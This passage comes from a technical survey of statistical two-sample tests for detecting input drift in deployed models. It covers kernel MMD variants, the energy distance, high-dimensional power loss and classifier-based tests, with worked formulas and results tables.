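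Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, likewise recommend the MMD for smooth differences and warn that it can miss subtle or localised ones. None of the other statistics they tried was best in every setting. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to using only mean embeddings. A given difference between two embeddings is stronger evidence in a direction where the data vary little than in one where they vary a lot. Normalised versions of the MMD account for this, unlike the plain MMD, but are more complicated.

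The **energy distance** comes from a separate line of work in statistics and uses distances in place of similarities:

Energy distance = 2 × E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

For the four-point example, the energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1, or 4. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that such distance-based tests are MMD tests with particular kernels. For the energy distance, the kernel is ½(|x| + |y| − |x − y|), and the squared MMD is half the energy distance. The energy distance has no kernel width to set, but a few extreme inputs can dominate it because distances have no upper limit.

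The least-squares density difference is also related to the MMD. It fits a function directly to the difference between the two densities and uses the integral of that function's square as the test statistic. Gretton and colleagues show that when this integral is calculated from two smoothed density estimates instead, it is a special case of the squared MMD.

### Finding the threshold

A fixed cut-off, like those for the population stability index, would not work for the MMD, because squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026). In the four-point example, making the kernel ten times as wide reduces the estimate from 1.13 to 0.08 on the same data.

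Unlike the KS test, the MMD test has no universal formula for its threshold. In large samples, the MMD estimate behaves under the null hypothesis like an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, and the weights depend on both the kernel and the unknown distribution of the inputs.

Most users therefore run a permutation test. Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, still choose it over the alternatives because its false-alarm guarantee holds for any sample size. One alternative fits a gamma distribution to the first two moments of the null distribution. Another, the Pearson curve, also uses the third moment and a bound on the fourth. Both are quick but have no guarantee. A spectral method estimates the unknown weights from the data and has a large-sample guarantee, but decomposing the whole table of similarities takes a lot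 of computation.

Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution. These are too cautious for most purposes. With 200 inputs per sample and a Gaussian kernel, one such threshold is 0.345 for the MMD itself, while the change in correlation above produces an MMD of only 0.19. Their experiments on brain recordings and gene activity show how much power this costs. The table gives the share of real differences that each test missed at the 5% level:

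| Data | Sample size | Features | MMD, resampled threshold | MMD, universal threshold | Spanning tree | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, set 1 | 4,000 | 63 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 42% |
| Brain recordings, set 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 3.3% | 99.7% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Normal and tumour tissue | 25 | 12,600 | 1.0% | 100% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Two cancer subtypes | 25 | 2,118 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

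The t-test, which compares only averages, did badly throughout. The spanning-tree test of 1979 did about as well as the MMD, so these results are not a strong reason to replace it with the MMD. But its false-alarm rate was less reliable, reaching 9.7% on a set of protein data, compared with about 6% for the MMD. Later work found that the MMD can lose power as the number of features grows.

### The cost of comparing every pair

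The estimate uses the similarity of every pair of inputs, so the computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 inputs each contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million. Storing the full table of similarities for the larger samples takes 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. A permutation test adds up the table again for every shuffle, so a test with 200 shuffles calculates the statistic 201 times, including once for the original samples.

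Gretton and colleagues proposed a much cheaper estimate that uses each input only once. It takes two reference inputs and two deployment inputs at a time, and computes:

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

The test then moves on to the next four inputs, and averages all the values of h at the end. The computing time grows in proportion to the sample size, and the computer can discard each group of four once it has updated the running average. The values of h are independent, so their average approximately follows a normal distribution and the test needs no shuffles.

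The faster test gives a much noisier estimate. To detect the change in correlation 95% of the time, the full test needs roughly 100 inputs per sample, and the faster test needs more than 4,000. Even so, the faster test computes fewer similarities, about 8,500 against 19,900. Gretton and colleagues saw the same pattern on three of four datasets, where the faster test reached a given error rate with far less computing but far more data. It suits a service that receives millions of inputs a day, but a hospital that collects a few hundred scans a week would do better to use every pair.

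**Random Fourier features** reduce the cost in a different way. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(ω(x − y)) over randomly drawn frequencies ω. Since cos(a − b) = cos a × cos b + sin a × sin b, the computer can process each input separately instead of comparing pairs:

1. Draw R random frequencies. For the kernel exp(−d²/2), they come from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each input, compute the cosine and sine of its product with each frequency.
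3. Average these 2R numbers over each sample.
4. Take the squared distance between the two lists of averages and divide it by R.

The result approximates the squared MMD with self-similarities included, and the computation required is proportional to the number of inputs times R. In the four-point example, a frequency of 1 gives 3.07, and the average over all frequencies is 1.53. A frequency of 2π gives zero because all four points are whole numbers and so have the same cosine and sine at that frequency.

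The test can therefore miss a real difference if it draws an unlucky set of frequencies. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, prove that for any fixed R, there are pairs of distributions that the test will hardly ever tell apart, no matter how much data it has. The test becomes consistent if R grows with the sample size, however slowly.

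Choi and Kim's simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. They compared normal distributions, slightly uneven uniform distributions and images of handwritten digits, all with a Gaussian kernel. With 200 frequencies, the approximation matched the power of the full test in every scenario except high-dimensional normal data, where it needed 1,000. At a sample size of 500, computing the statistic once took 0.0017 seconds with 200 frequencies. Computing it in full took 0.041 seconds, 24 times as long, and this ratio increases with the sample size.

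### Kernel tests without permutations

Since 2022, statisticians have found versions of the MMD whose distribution under the null hypothesis is approximately normal. A test that uses one of these versions computes its statistic only once and, at the 5% level, raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1.645.

Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, achieved this by splitting each sample in half. Their cross-MMD estimates the witness function from one half of the data and evaluates it on the other. Because it uses different inputs for each step, it can compare the function's average over the reference inputs with its average over the deployment inputs much as a t-test would.

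Shekhar and colleagues report that the cross-MMD test is hundreds of times faster than the permutation version but loses a factor of about √2 in power. That factor applies to the signal-to-noise ratio, and it can lower the detection rate considerably. Under their formula relating the two tests, when the permutation test detects a shift 80% of the time, the cross-MMD test detects it about 55% of the time. When the permutation test detects a shift 99% of the time, the cross-MMD test detects it about 88% of the time.

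*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, October 2025) introduced the martingale MMD, which avoids splitting the data. The test pairs each reference input with a deployment input and works through the pairs in order. At each pair, it estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs only, then records the function's value at the new reference input minus its value at the new deployment input. If the distributions are the same, this difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier pairs were. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and with many pairs it is approximately normal under mild conditions.

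Write h(i, j) for the quantity h above, computed from pairs i and j. With n pairs, the calculation is:

aᵢ = (1/i) × Σ h(i, j), summed over all j < i

η = (a₂ + … + aₙ) / √(a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The test compares η with 1.645. It uses the same pairwise similarities as the full MMD, so its running time still grows with the square of the sample size, but it needs only one pass over them, while a test with 200 shuffles needs 201. How much time this saves depends on the software. A program that stores the similarities only has to add them up again for each shuffle, which takes little time compared with calculating distances between embeddings of a thousand numbers. The saving is largest when the similarities do not fit in memory and the program has to recompute them for each shuffle.

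Chatterjee and Ramdas found that the normal approximation worked well with 200 inputs per sample and up to 500 dimensions. When they shifted the means of normal distributions, the martingale test had slightly less power than the MMD with 200 permutations, about the same as the cross-MMD, and clearly more than the fast estimate that uses each input once. *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026) applies the same approach to testing whether variables are related.

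The martingale test's false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, while the permutation test's guarantee is exact. The martingale test also needs samples of equal size, so a team with 50,000 reference inputs and 500 recent ones would have to discard most of the reference data. Its result depends on the order of the pairs, so an analyst who tried several orders and reported the largest η would raise too many false alarms.

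Permutations are fast enough for many monitoring teams, such as those that run a weekly check. At the speed Choi and Kim measured for a sample size of 500, computing the full statistic 201 times takes about eight seconds. The faster tests become useful with tens of thousands of inputs, or when a team runs thousands of comparisons a day.

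## Why tests lose power as dimension grows, from 2015

Kernel and distance tests lose power as the number of features, or dimension, grows, provided that the true difference between the distributions stays the same size. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues showed this in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015. In the early 2010s, many researchers had believed that these tests escaped the curse of dimensionality, which is the rapid growth in the amount of data that many statistical methods need as features are added.

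### Estimation and detection

The belief had some mathematical support, because Gretton and colleagues had proved that the error of an MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the number of features. Reddi and colleagues accept this, but point out that an accurate estimate does not guarantee a powerful test. The true MMD can also shrink as the dimension grows, and the test then has to distinguish a smaller value from zero.

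From here on, d is the number of features. Suppose that P and Q are normal distributions with independent features of variance 1, that their means are a distance δ apart, and that the kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2γ²)). Then, approximately:

MMD² ≈ δ² / (γ² × (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

A common rule sets the width γ to the median distance between inputs, which grows as √d. With γ = √d and δ = 1, the squared MMD is about 0.0036 for 100 features and 0.00037 for 1,000. With the fixed width γ = 1 used in the earlier examples, it is far smaller, less than 10⁻²⁴ for 100 features.

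The examples that researchers chose also encouraged the belief. If P has its mean at the origin, an experimenter could put the mean of Q at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1) as the dimension grows. With the second option, every added feature adds a difference, so the problem gets easier. Gretton and colleagues used (1, 1, …, 1) in one experiment and found that power fell only slowly. In another paper from 2012, an experiment used (1, 0, …, 0) and power fell fast.

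Reddi and colleagues therefore proposed a **fair alternative**: as the dimension grows, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q should stay constant. This is the quantity inside the Jensen–Shannon distance, and it limits how well any test can distinguish two distributions. For the normal distributions above it equals δ²/2, so (1, 0, …, 0) is fair and (1, 1, …, 1) is not. They ran three two-sample experiments of this kind:

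| Difference between P and Q | Kernel | Widths tried | Power as d grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal feature has its mean shifted by 1 | Gaussian | 1 to d | fell at every width, and was highest with the median rule |
| One Laplace feature has its mean shifted by 1 | Laplace | 1 to d² | fell at every width, but widths of d and d² beat the median rule |
| One normal feature has variance 4 instead of 1 | Gaussian | 1 to d | fell at every width |

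They also tried distance correlation, a relative of the energy distance that tests whether two sets of variables are independent. Its power also fell as dimension grew, although one of its proponents had described that power as "very good especially for high dimensions". Removing the bias from the statistic did not help.

Holding the KL divergence constant as dimension grows is the right comparison when a team adds irrelevant columns to a table, but it is too pessimistic if the added columns also shift.

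### How much data a mean shift requires

The ratio of the MMD to the random variation in its estimate determines the test's power. A shrinking MMD therefore does not by itself prove a loss of power, because the variation may shrink as well. The ratio is easy to work out for the linear kernel, which compares only means, when each sample has n inputs and the d features are independent with variance 1.

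1. Pair each reference input with a deployment input and subtract, which gives n difference vectors. Each feature of a difference vector has variance 2.
2. Multiply two difference vectors feature by feature and add up the results. On average, this inner product equals δ², the squared distance between the means. That is the signal.
3. If nothing has changed, each feature contributes a variance of 2 × 2 = 4 to the inner product, so its total variance is 4d.
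4. The MMD estimate averages this product over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of difference vectors. The products are uncorrelated, so the variance of the average is about 8d/n², and the noise is √(8d)/n.

The signal does not depend on d, but the noise grows as √d. For 80% power at the 5% level, the signal must be about 2.49 times the noise (1.645 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power), so:

n ≈ 2.49 × √(8d) / δ²

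| Features | Inputs per sample for δ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 220 |
| 10,000 | 700 |
| 100,000 | 2,200 |

A test with a hundred times as many features needs ten times as much data. The amount of data needed is more sensitive to the size of the shift, and halving the shift quadruples it. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller formula that includes a second source of noise, which raises the first figure to about 230.

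They also proved that, under some conditions on the data and with a sufficiently wide kernel, the Gaussian-kernel MMD and a version of the energy distance have the same power against a mean shift as the linear kernel. The proof does not cover the median rule, though their simulations suggest the result still holds. This favors the Gaussian kernel, which can also detect changes other than a shift in the mean.

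Ramdas and colleagues also show that, for independent features of equal variance, no test can do better against mean shifts in every possible direction, so the loss of power is not caused by using kernels. An analyst who knew in advance which feature would shift by one standard deviation could test that feature alone, with about 16 inputs per sample at any d. More inputs are needed when the analyst doesn't know which feature will shift.

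Test statistics that take less computation lose more power as dimension grows. Ramdas, Reddi and Póczos (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, derived the power of the fast MMD estimate that uses each input only once. With the linear kernel, that estimate averages only n/2 products, so its noise is √(8d/n) and n must grow in proportion to d. For δ = 1 and 1,000 features, it needs about 49,000 inputs per sample instead of 220.

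### When all distances are nearly equal

Kernel tests depend on distances between inputs, and in high dimensions these distances become nearly equal. For two inputs with d independent standard normal features, the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance itself averages about 44.7 with 1,000 features and about 447 with 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. With 1,000 features, a shift of δ = 1 raises the typical distance between the samples from 44.72 to 44.73.

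Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, showed that under broad conditions the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of features grows. They observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 features. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example of 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87.

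Distances can remain informative despite this concentration. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes cases in which the relative gap between the nearest and farthest points vanishes, yet a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very likely to be the right one. Two-sample tests can even gain power as dimension grows. If every one of d features shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the signal grows in proportion to d and the noise only in proportion to √d. The required sample then falls from about 70 inputs with 100 features to about 22 with 1,000, even though the distances are more concentrated.

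### What common kernels miss

The concentration of distances limits which changes a kernel test can detect. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, almost all squared distances lie between 1,800 and 2,200. Over this narrow range, a Gaussian kernel with its width set by the median rule is nearly linear in squared distance. Its average therefore depends almost entirely on the average squared distance, which is determined by the features' means and total variance. Other differences between P and Q have little effect on the result.

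Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, made this precise for tests based on the energy distance and on the MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. If P and Q have the same means and total variance, the power of these tests falls to the false-alarm rate as the dimension and sample sizes grow. Total variance is the sum of the features' variances, so it can stay the same when some of them rise and others fall. The theorem applies when the number of features far exceeds the product of the two sample sizes. Two samples of 1,000 would need well over a million features.

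Their simulations show the problem in less extreme conditions, with 500 features and samples of 70 and 30. The reference features were standard normal, and some or all of the deployment features were +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, but a histogram of any changed feature would reveal the difference. The Gaussian, Laplace and ordinary energy-distance tests had little power, even when all 500 features had changed.

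An energy distance based on the sum of absolute differences, |x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|, did much better. This statistic equals the sum of the energy distances of the individual features, so it responds to any change in a single feature's distribution. It also did better than the other tests on records of earthquakes and of electricity use by kettles and microwaves. But like the single-feature tests, it can't detect changes that affect only the relationships between features.

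In another simulation, the reference features were 500 independent coin flips, and the deployment features were coin flips that came in identical pairs. Each feature's own distribution was unchanged. All the distance tests lost much of their power, although the MMD easily detects a change in correlation when there are only two features. The MMD can therefore lose its main advantage over single-feature tests in high dimensions.

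More data can restore some of this ability. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) finds that the MMD can detect differences only in the first two moments (means, variances and correlations) if the sample size grows more slowly than d^1.5, where d is the dimension, and only in the first four, which include skewness and heavy tails, if it grows more slowly than d^3.5. In practice, the required sample size can quickly become impossible to reach. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* tested two distributions with the same mean that occupy alternate corners of a cube, half the corners each. With 100 inputs per sample, none of the 50 kernels tried could detect the difference by dimension 16, where each distribution covers 32,768 corners.

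### One large change or many small ones

A shift of δ = 1 can mean that one feature moves by a full standard deviation or that 1,000 features each move by 0.032. The linear-kernel test has the same power in both cases, because it depends only on the total distance between the means. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction behave very differently. The table compares the two approaches for independent features, using a test on each feature's average and counting any flagged feature as an alarm:

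| Shift with δ = 1 | Inputs per sample, linear kernel | Inputs per sample, separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 features | 220 | 48 |
| All of 1,000 features | 220 | 2,500 |
| One of 100,000 features | 2,200 | 69 |
| All of 100,000 features | 2,200 | 150,000 |

Separate tests are much better at finding a change in one feature, because the corrected threshold rises very slowly with the number of features, but they are much worse at finding a change spread thinly across many features. A faulty sensor usually affects a few features, and a change in the patient population affects many. A team that expects both has good reason to run both kinds of test, each at a 2.5% significance level.

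### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The calculations so far assume that features vary independently, or nearly so. Real features often depend heavily on one another. Rotating a picture of the digit 8 through 90 degrees changes hundreds of pixels, but the angle alone determines every pixel, so the resulting images all lie along a single curve. Their **intrinsic dimension** is 1, however many pixels they have.

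Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, proved that the power of a kernel test on manifold data depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, not on the number of features. They tested this with two sets of images of a rotated 8, which had different distributions of angles. The power stayed roughly constant as they increased the image size from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 pixels (100 to 1,600 features). Adding moderate random noise to every pixel also did little to reduce the power, except when the kernel was very narrow.

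Tests still need larger samples when the intrinsic dimension is high. For smooth densities, Cheng and Xie guarantee detection once the sample size n exceeds a multiple of Δ^−(2 + k/4), where k is the intrinsic dimension and Δ is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. Halving Δ therefore multiplies the sample size required for the guarantee by about 5 when k is 1 and by about 23 when k is 10. Cheng and Xie suspect the true requirement is lower.

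Their theory also favours narrower kernels than the median rule gives when there is plenty of data. They compared about 6,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits with a similar set in which 2.5% came from one cluster of 1s. A kernel about a quarter of the median-rule width separated the two sets more clearly. This was a single trial, but Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, reports something similar for embeddings. An attack designed to leave means, covariances and several other statistics almost unchanged evaded tests based on those statistics, and only a kernel test with a width matched to the change detected it.

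Some evidence suggests that low intrinsic dimension is common. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers are reasonably accurate on many high-dimensional datasets, which would be impossible if distances carried no information. It offers low intrinsic dimension as a possible explanation. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes high-dimensional data, including embeddings, as lying on or near low-dimensional surfaces.

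### Many pixels, few independent changes

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the number of pixels in an image is a poor guide to how much data a test needs. When features are correlated, the d in the noise formula becomes the sum of the squared entries of their covariance matrix. For an image of 100,000 pixels made up of 100 independent patches, each with 1,000 identical pixels of variance 1, the sum is 100 × 1,000², or 100 million.

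Suppose a new scanner brightens every pixel by 0.1 standard deviations. Then δ² is 1,000, and the test needs about 70 images per sample, the same number as for 100 independent features that each shift by 0.1 standard deviations. Doubling the resolution would not change the number of images needed, because the signal and the noise would grow by the same factor.

The same dependence makes a very local fault harder to find. If a single pixel becomes brighter by one standard deviation, δ² is only 1, and the test needs about 70,000 images per sample. With 100,000 independent pixels, it would need 2,200 per sample. The natural variation of the patches hides the fault from this test, although comparing each pixel with its neighbours would reveal it in a single image.

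Compressing images before testing, for example with principal component analysis or an autoencoder, can therefore make some changes easier to detect and others harder. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a test that keeps only the leading components of a kernel. The test gains power when the change is concentrated in those components, but has almost none when the change lies in the components it discards. Learning a kernel from examples of the change may also help, but leaves less data for the test.

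## Classifiers used as tests, from 2016

A **domain classifier** is a model trained to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can reliably beat guessing on inputs it wasn't trained on, so a classifier that does beat guessing is evidence of an input shift. The user doesn't have to specify in advance which features or kernel would reveal the change.

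Friedman (2003), in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, had already proposed using a classifier to compare two samples. The classifier only gives each input a score for how strongly it resembles one sample rather than the other. A single-feature test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov then compares the two sets of scores. Many neuroscientists and geneticists instead test whether the classifier's accuracy is better than chance, and Rosenblatt and colleagues list examples from as early as 1999. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, applied the accuracy version with neural networks and called it the **classifier two-sample test (C2ST)**.

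### Comparing accuracy with chance

The test has five steps:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every deployment input 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled inputs and split them, usually in half, into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. It gives any input a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the input came from the deployment sample.
4. Score the held-out inputs, and predict "deployment" for every score above 0.5.
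5. Compare the share of correct predictions with 50%.

Under the null hypothesis, each held-out prediction has a ½ chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. With n held-out inputs in total, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the accuracy exceeds ½ + 1.645/(2√n), which is about 56% for 200 held-out inputs and about 52% for 2,000. The exact binomial test requires at least 113 correct predictions out of 200, or 1,038 out of 2,000.

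Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power at the 5% level is Φ((ε√n − 0.82)/√(¼ − ε²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable:

| True accuracy | Power, 200 held-out inputs | Power, 2,000 held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14% | 56% |
| 55% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 89% | almost 100% |

A classifier can have low accuracy even when the shift is serious. Suppose the share of 5s among handwritten digits rises from 10% to 30%. The best possible classifier predicts "deployment" for every 5 and "reference" for every other digit. It correctly labels 30% of the deployment images and 90% of the reference images, so its accuracy is only 60%. In general, with samples of equal size, the best accuracy is ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities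 that P and Q give to any one set of inputs.

Samples of unequal size need an adjustment. With 50,000 reference inputs and 500 recent deployment inputs, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is right 99% of the time without detecting any change. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) prove in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* that no test built on the classifier with the lowest overall error is consistent in this situation. They instead average the error rates on the two samples, so that guessing always gives an error of 50%, and replace the score cut-off of 0.5 with the deployment sample's share of the training data, here about 0.01. An input ten times as common in deployment as in the reference period would score about 0.09, so it would count as "deployment" under the new cut-off but "reference" under the old one.

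### What accuracy leaves out

Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same prediction, so accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the classifier was. This can discard most of the evidence. In the example of the faulty sensor that returns 9999 for 3% of inputs, suppose the held-out set has 1,000 inputs from each sample. A good classifier gives the 30 impossible readings scores close to 1. It can't distinguish the other 1,970 inputs, so suppose their scores scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02. About half of those predictions will be right by chance, and the random variation in that number is large enough to obscure the 30 clear cases.

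| Statistic | Expected value | Value under the null hypothesis | Standard deviation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.75% | 50% | 1.1 points | 17% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.515 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 31% |
| Difference between mean scores | 0.015 | 0 | 0.003 | almost 100% |

In this setting, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the ranking measure from the London screening trial, is the probability that a random deployment input scores higher than a random reference input. *AUC optimization and the two-sample problem* (2009) learns a scoring function from half of the data and then tests how it ranks the other half. Ranks contain more information than labels, but they place an impossible reading just above the highest ordinary one, however large the gap between their scores. The difference between mean scores uses the full gap. It loses this advantage if the classifier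 overfits and gives ordinary readings widely varying scores, which would add a lot of noise.

*Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) averages the **logit**, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the classifier's score. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. The test statistic is the mean logit of the held-out deployment inputs minus that of the held-out reference inputs. With a perfect classifier and samples of equal size, the logit equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, and the statistic estimates KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P). *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) also uses the scores to approximate the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

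In Cheng and Cloninger's simulations, tests based on logits and on accuracy did about equally well when the mean of a normal distribution shifted, but logits did much better when a small share of the inputs moved to a narrow bump in the tail. For one such case, with 8% of the inputs in the bump, they calculated that perfect classifiers would achieve similar signal-to-noise ratios, 0.271 for logits and 0.259 for accuracy. Much of the practical advantage of logits therefore probably arises because real classifiers are imperfect, and their labels are erratic where the scores are close to 0.5.

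In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) estimate the KL divergence from the scores by averaging the logarithm of the density ratio over held-out deployment inputs. They use the same measure for changes in the inputs, the correct answers and the relationship between them, so a team with some labelled recent data can compare the sizes of these changes.

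### Splitting the data or refitting the classifier

A classifier can memorise its training data, so its accuracy on that data is above 50% even when nothing has changed. Splitting the data and measuring accuracy only on the held-out inputs avoids this problem. The p-value also takes little compute, because the classifier is fixed before it scores those inputs. A permutation test only has to reshuffle the held-out labels and recompute the statistic from the stored scores.

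The alternative is to reshuffle the labels of the whole dataset and train a new classifier after every reshuffle. The false-alarm guarantee then holds even for accuracy on the training data, because the classifier has the same opportunity to memorise each shuffled dataset. Friedman recommended this for scores computed on the training inputs. But if training takes five minutes, 999 reshuffles take 83 hours.

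A random forest can be tested without setting data aside. It is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random draw from the data, so about a third of the trees are trained without any given input. Testing each input on only those trees gives the **out-of-bag error**, which uses every input for both training and testing. The errors on different inputs depend on one another, so the binomial threshold no longer applies. Hediger and colleagues therefore refit the forest after each of 100 reshuffles, and they report substantially more power than with a split.

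They also tested a change that no single-feature test can detect, raising the correlation between two of five normally distributed features from 0 to 0.8. With 300 inputs in each sample, the p-value was 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest possible with 100 reshuffles. Still, they recommend kernel tests when the change lies mostly in the relationships between features, and random forests when individual features have changed, even if only a few. Friedman had made a similar distinction, expecting decision trees to do better when few variables differ, and nearest-neighbour or kernel methods when many do.

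### The price of testing through a classifier

Classification seems harder than testing, because it requires a rule for every input, while a test requires only a yes or no. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to avoid solving a more general problem as a step toward a specific one, and ask how much power a test loses by using a classifier. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) answered this question in an expanded paper with the same title.

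Their most general result covers any classifier and any number of features. If the true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin as the samples grow, the power approaches 100%. This holds for a threshold based on the normal approximation and for both kinds of permutation test, which can use as few as 20 reshuffles at the 5% level. The theorem does not help find a classifier that beats chance, which is the difficult part in practice.

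A more exact result applies when two normal distributions differ only in their means, the classifier is linear, the samples are equal in size, and the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size. The accuracy test then has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.564, against the best direct test of the means, so it needs √π, or about 1.77, times as much data. For a shift of one standard deviation among 1,000 independent features, it needs about 390 inputs per sample instead of the 220 calculated earlier.

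Splitting the data accounts for √2 of this factor, the same loss that Shekhar and colleagues found for the cross-MMD. Reducing the scores to labels accounts for the remaining √(π/2), or 1.25. A test on mean scores would avoid this second loss and need about 310 inputs.

So the loss of power from using a classifier is moderate and does not grow with the number of features. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts who can say precisely what kind of change matters, and have a good test for it, use that test, especially when data are scarce. They recommend a classifier for abundant, highly structured data such as images, when nobody can specify the likely differences.

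### A kernel test with one learned feature

The classifier test and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are closely related. Let h(x) be the score that a trained classifier gives to input x, and define a kernel as the product of two scores, k(x, y) = h(x) × h(y). For independent inputs, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The three terms of the squared MMD then become:

MMD² = (mean of h over P)² + (mean of h over Q)² − 2 × (mean of h over P) × (mean of h over Q)

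This is the square of the difference between the mean scores. The classifier test is thus a kernel test in which each input has a single feature, the score, learned from the training half. The score serves as the witness function, in place of one derived from a fixed kernel. A kernel built from one score is not characteristic. If the classifier has learned nothing useful, the test has almost no power, however many held-out inputs there are.

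Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, show that accuracy fits the same description. With equal samples, it is ½ plus half the difference between the means of a witness function that takes only the values 0 and 1. They also worked out how to train the best continuous witness. The power of the test depends on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the difference between the mean scores divided by their random variation. For equal samples, the function that minimises the average squared error in predicting the labels also maximises this ratio, and the two are related by:

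squared error = 0.25 / (1 + SNR²)

A score of 0.5 for every input gives an error of 0.25. If training reduces the error on new inputs to 0.24, the SNR is 0.20, and the test has about 89% power with 200 held-out inputs. A classifier that predicts only slightly better than chance can therefore make a good test. The best possible score is the true probability that an input belongs to the deployment sample, so cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, has the same optimum.

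### Automating the choice of classifier

Standard software can search for a good witness because ordinary prediction error is the right objective. AutoML programs try many types of model and settings, combine the best ones, and stop at a time limit. Kübler and colleagues split the data in half, used an AutoML program called AutoGluon with a five-minute limit, and calculated p-values by permuting the held-out scores.

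They ran it on the benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, which applies 33 simulated shifts to each of two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The shifts include added noise, rotations and the removal of one class, and some affect only a tenth of the images. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% level, by the number of images in each sample before the split:

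| Version of the test | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML, trained on squared error | 24% | 46% | 67% | 87% |
| AutoML, classifier probabilities | 19% | 46% | 67% | 87% |
| AutoML, classifier labels only | 14% | 43% | 59% | 86% |
| One fixed classifier, labels only | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The results support both parts of the theory. The two versions with continuous scores performed alike with 100 or more images, and rounding the probabilities to labels lowered the power at every sample size. But the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of statistic. With labels alone, the automated search detected twice as many shifts at 100 images as the fixed classifier. The default AutoML test also beat two recent kernel tests except in small samples. With up to 1,000 images, however, it did no better than separate tests on the outputs of a classifier trained beforehand.

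Kübler and colleagues also tried those outputs as inputs to AutoML. With 100 images per sample, this raised the detection rate for a missing class from 50% to 77%. For mild noise at the medium level, with 10,000 images, it lowered the detection rate from 83% to 13%, because the outputs hardly changed when the noise was added. They advise users who know how their samples might differ to use that knowledge, and note that a t-test is better if only the mean of a single normally distributed feature can have changed.

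### Finding out what changed

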